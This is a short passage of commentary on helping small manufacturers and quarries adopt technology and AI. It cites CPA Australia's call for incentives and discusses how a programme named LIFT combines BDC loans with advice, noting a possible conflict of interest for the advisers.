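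For factories and small quarries, advice may matter more than money. CPA Australia, an accountants' association, wants incentives for small businesses to adopt technology and says that laying the foundations is not enough, according to CommsRoom's *SMEs risk falling behind without support for AI adoption, says CPA Australia*. A cheap loan can buy a robot, but it doesn't repair faulty sensors or keep a plant's daily production meetings going. LIFT sensibly combines BDC's loans with expert advice on which projects are worth doing. The advice helps only if the advisers are free to recommend against a purchase, which is harder for a bank whose programme has a target for the number of companies it equips.
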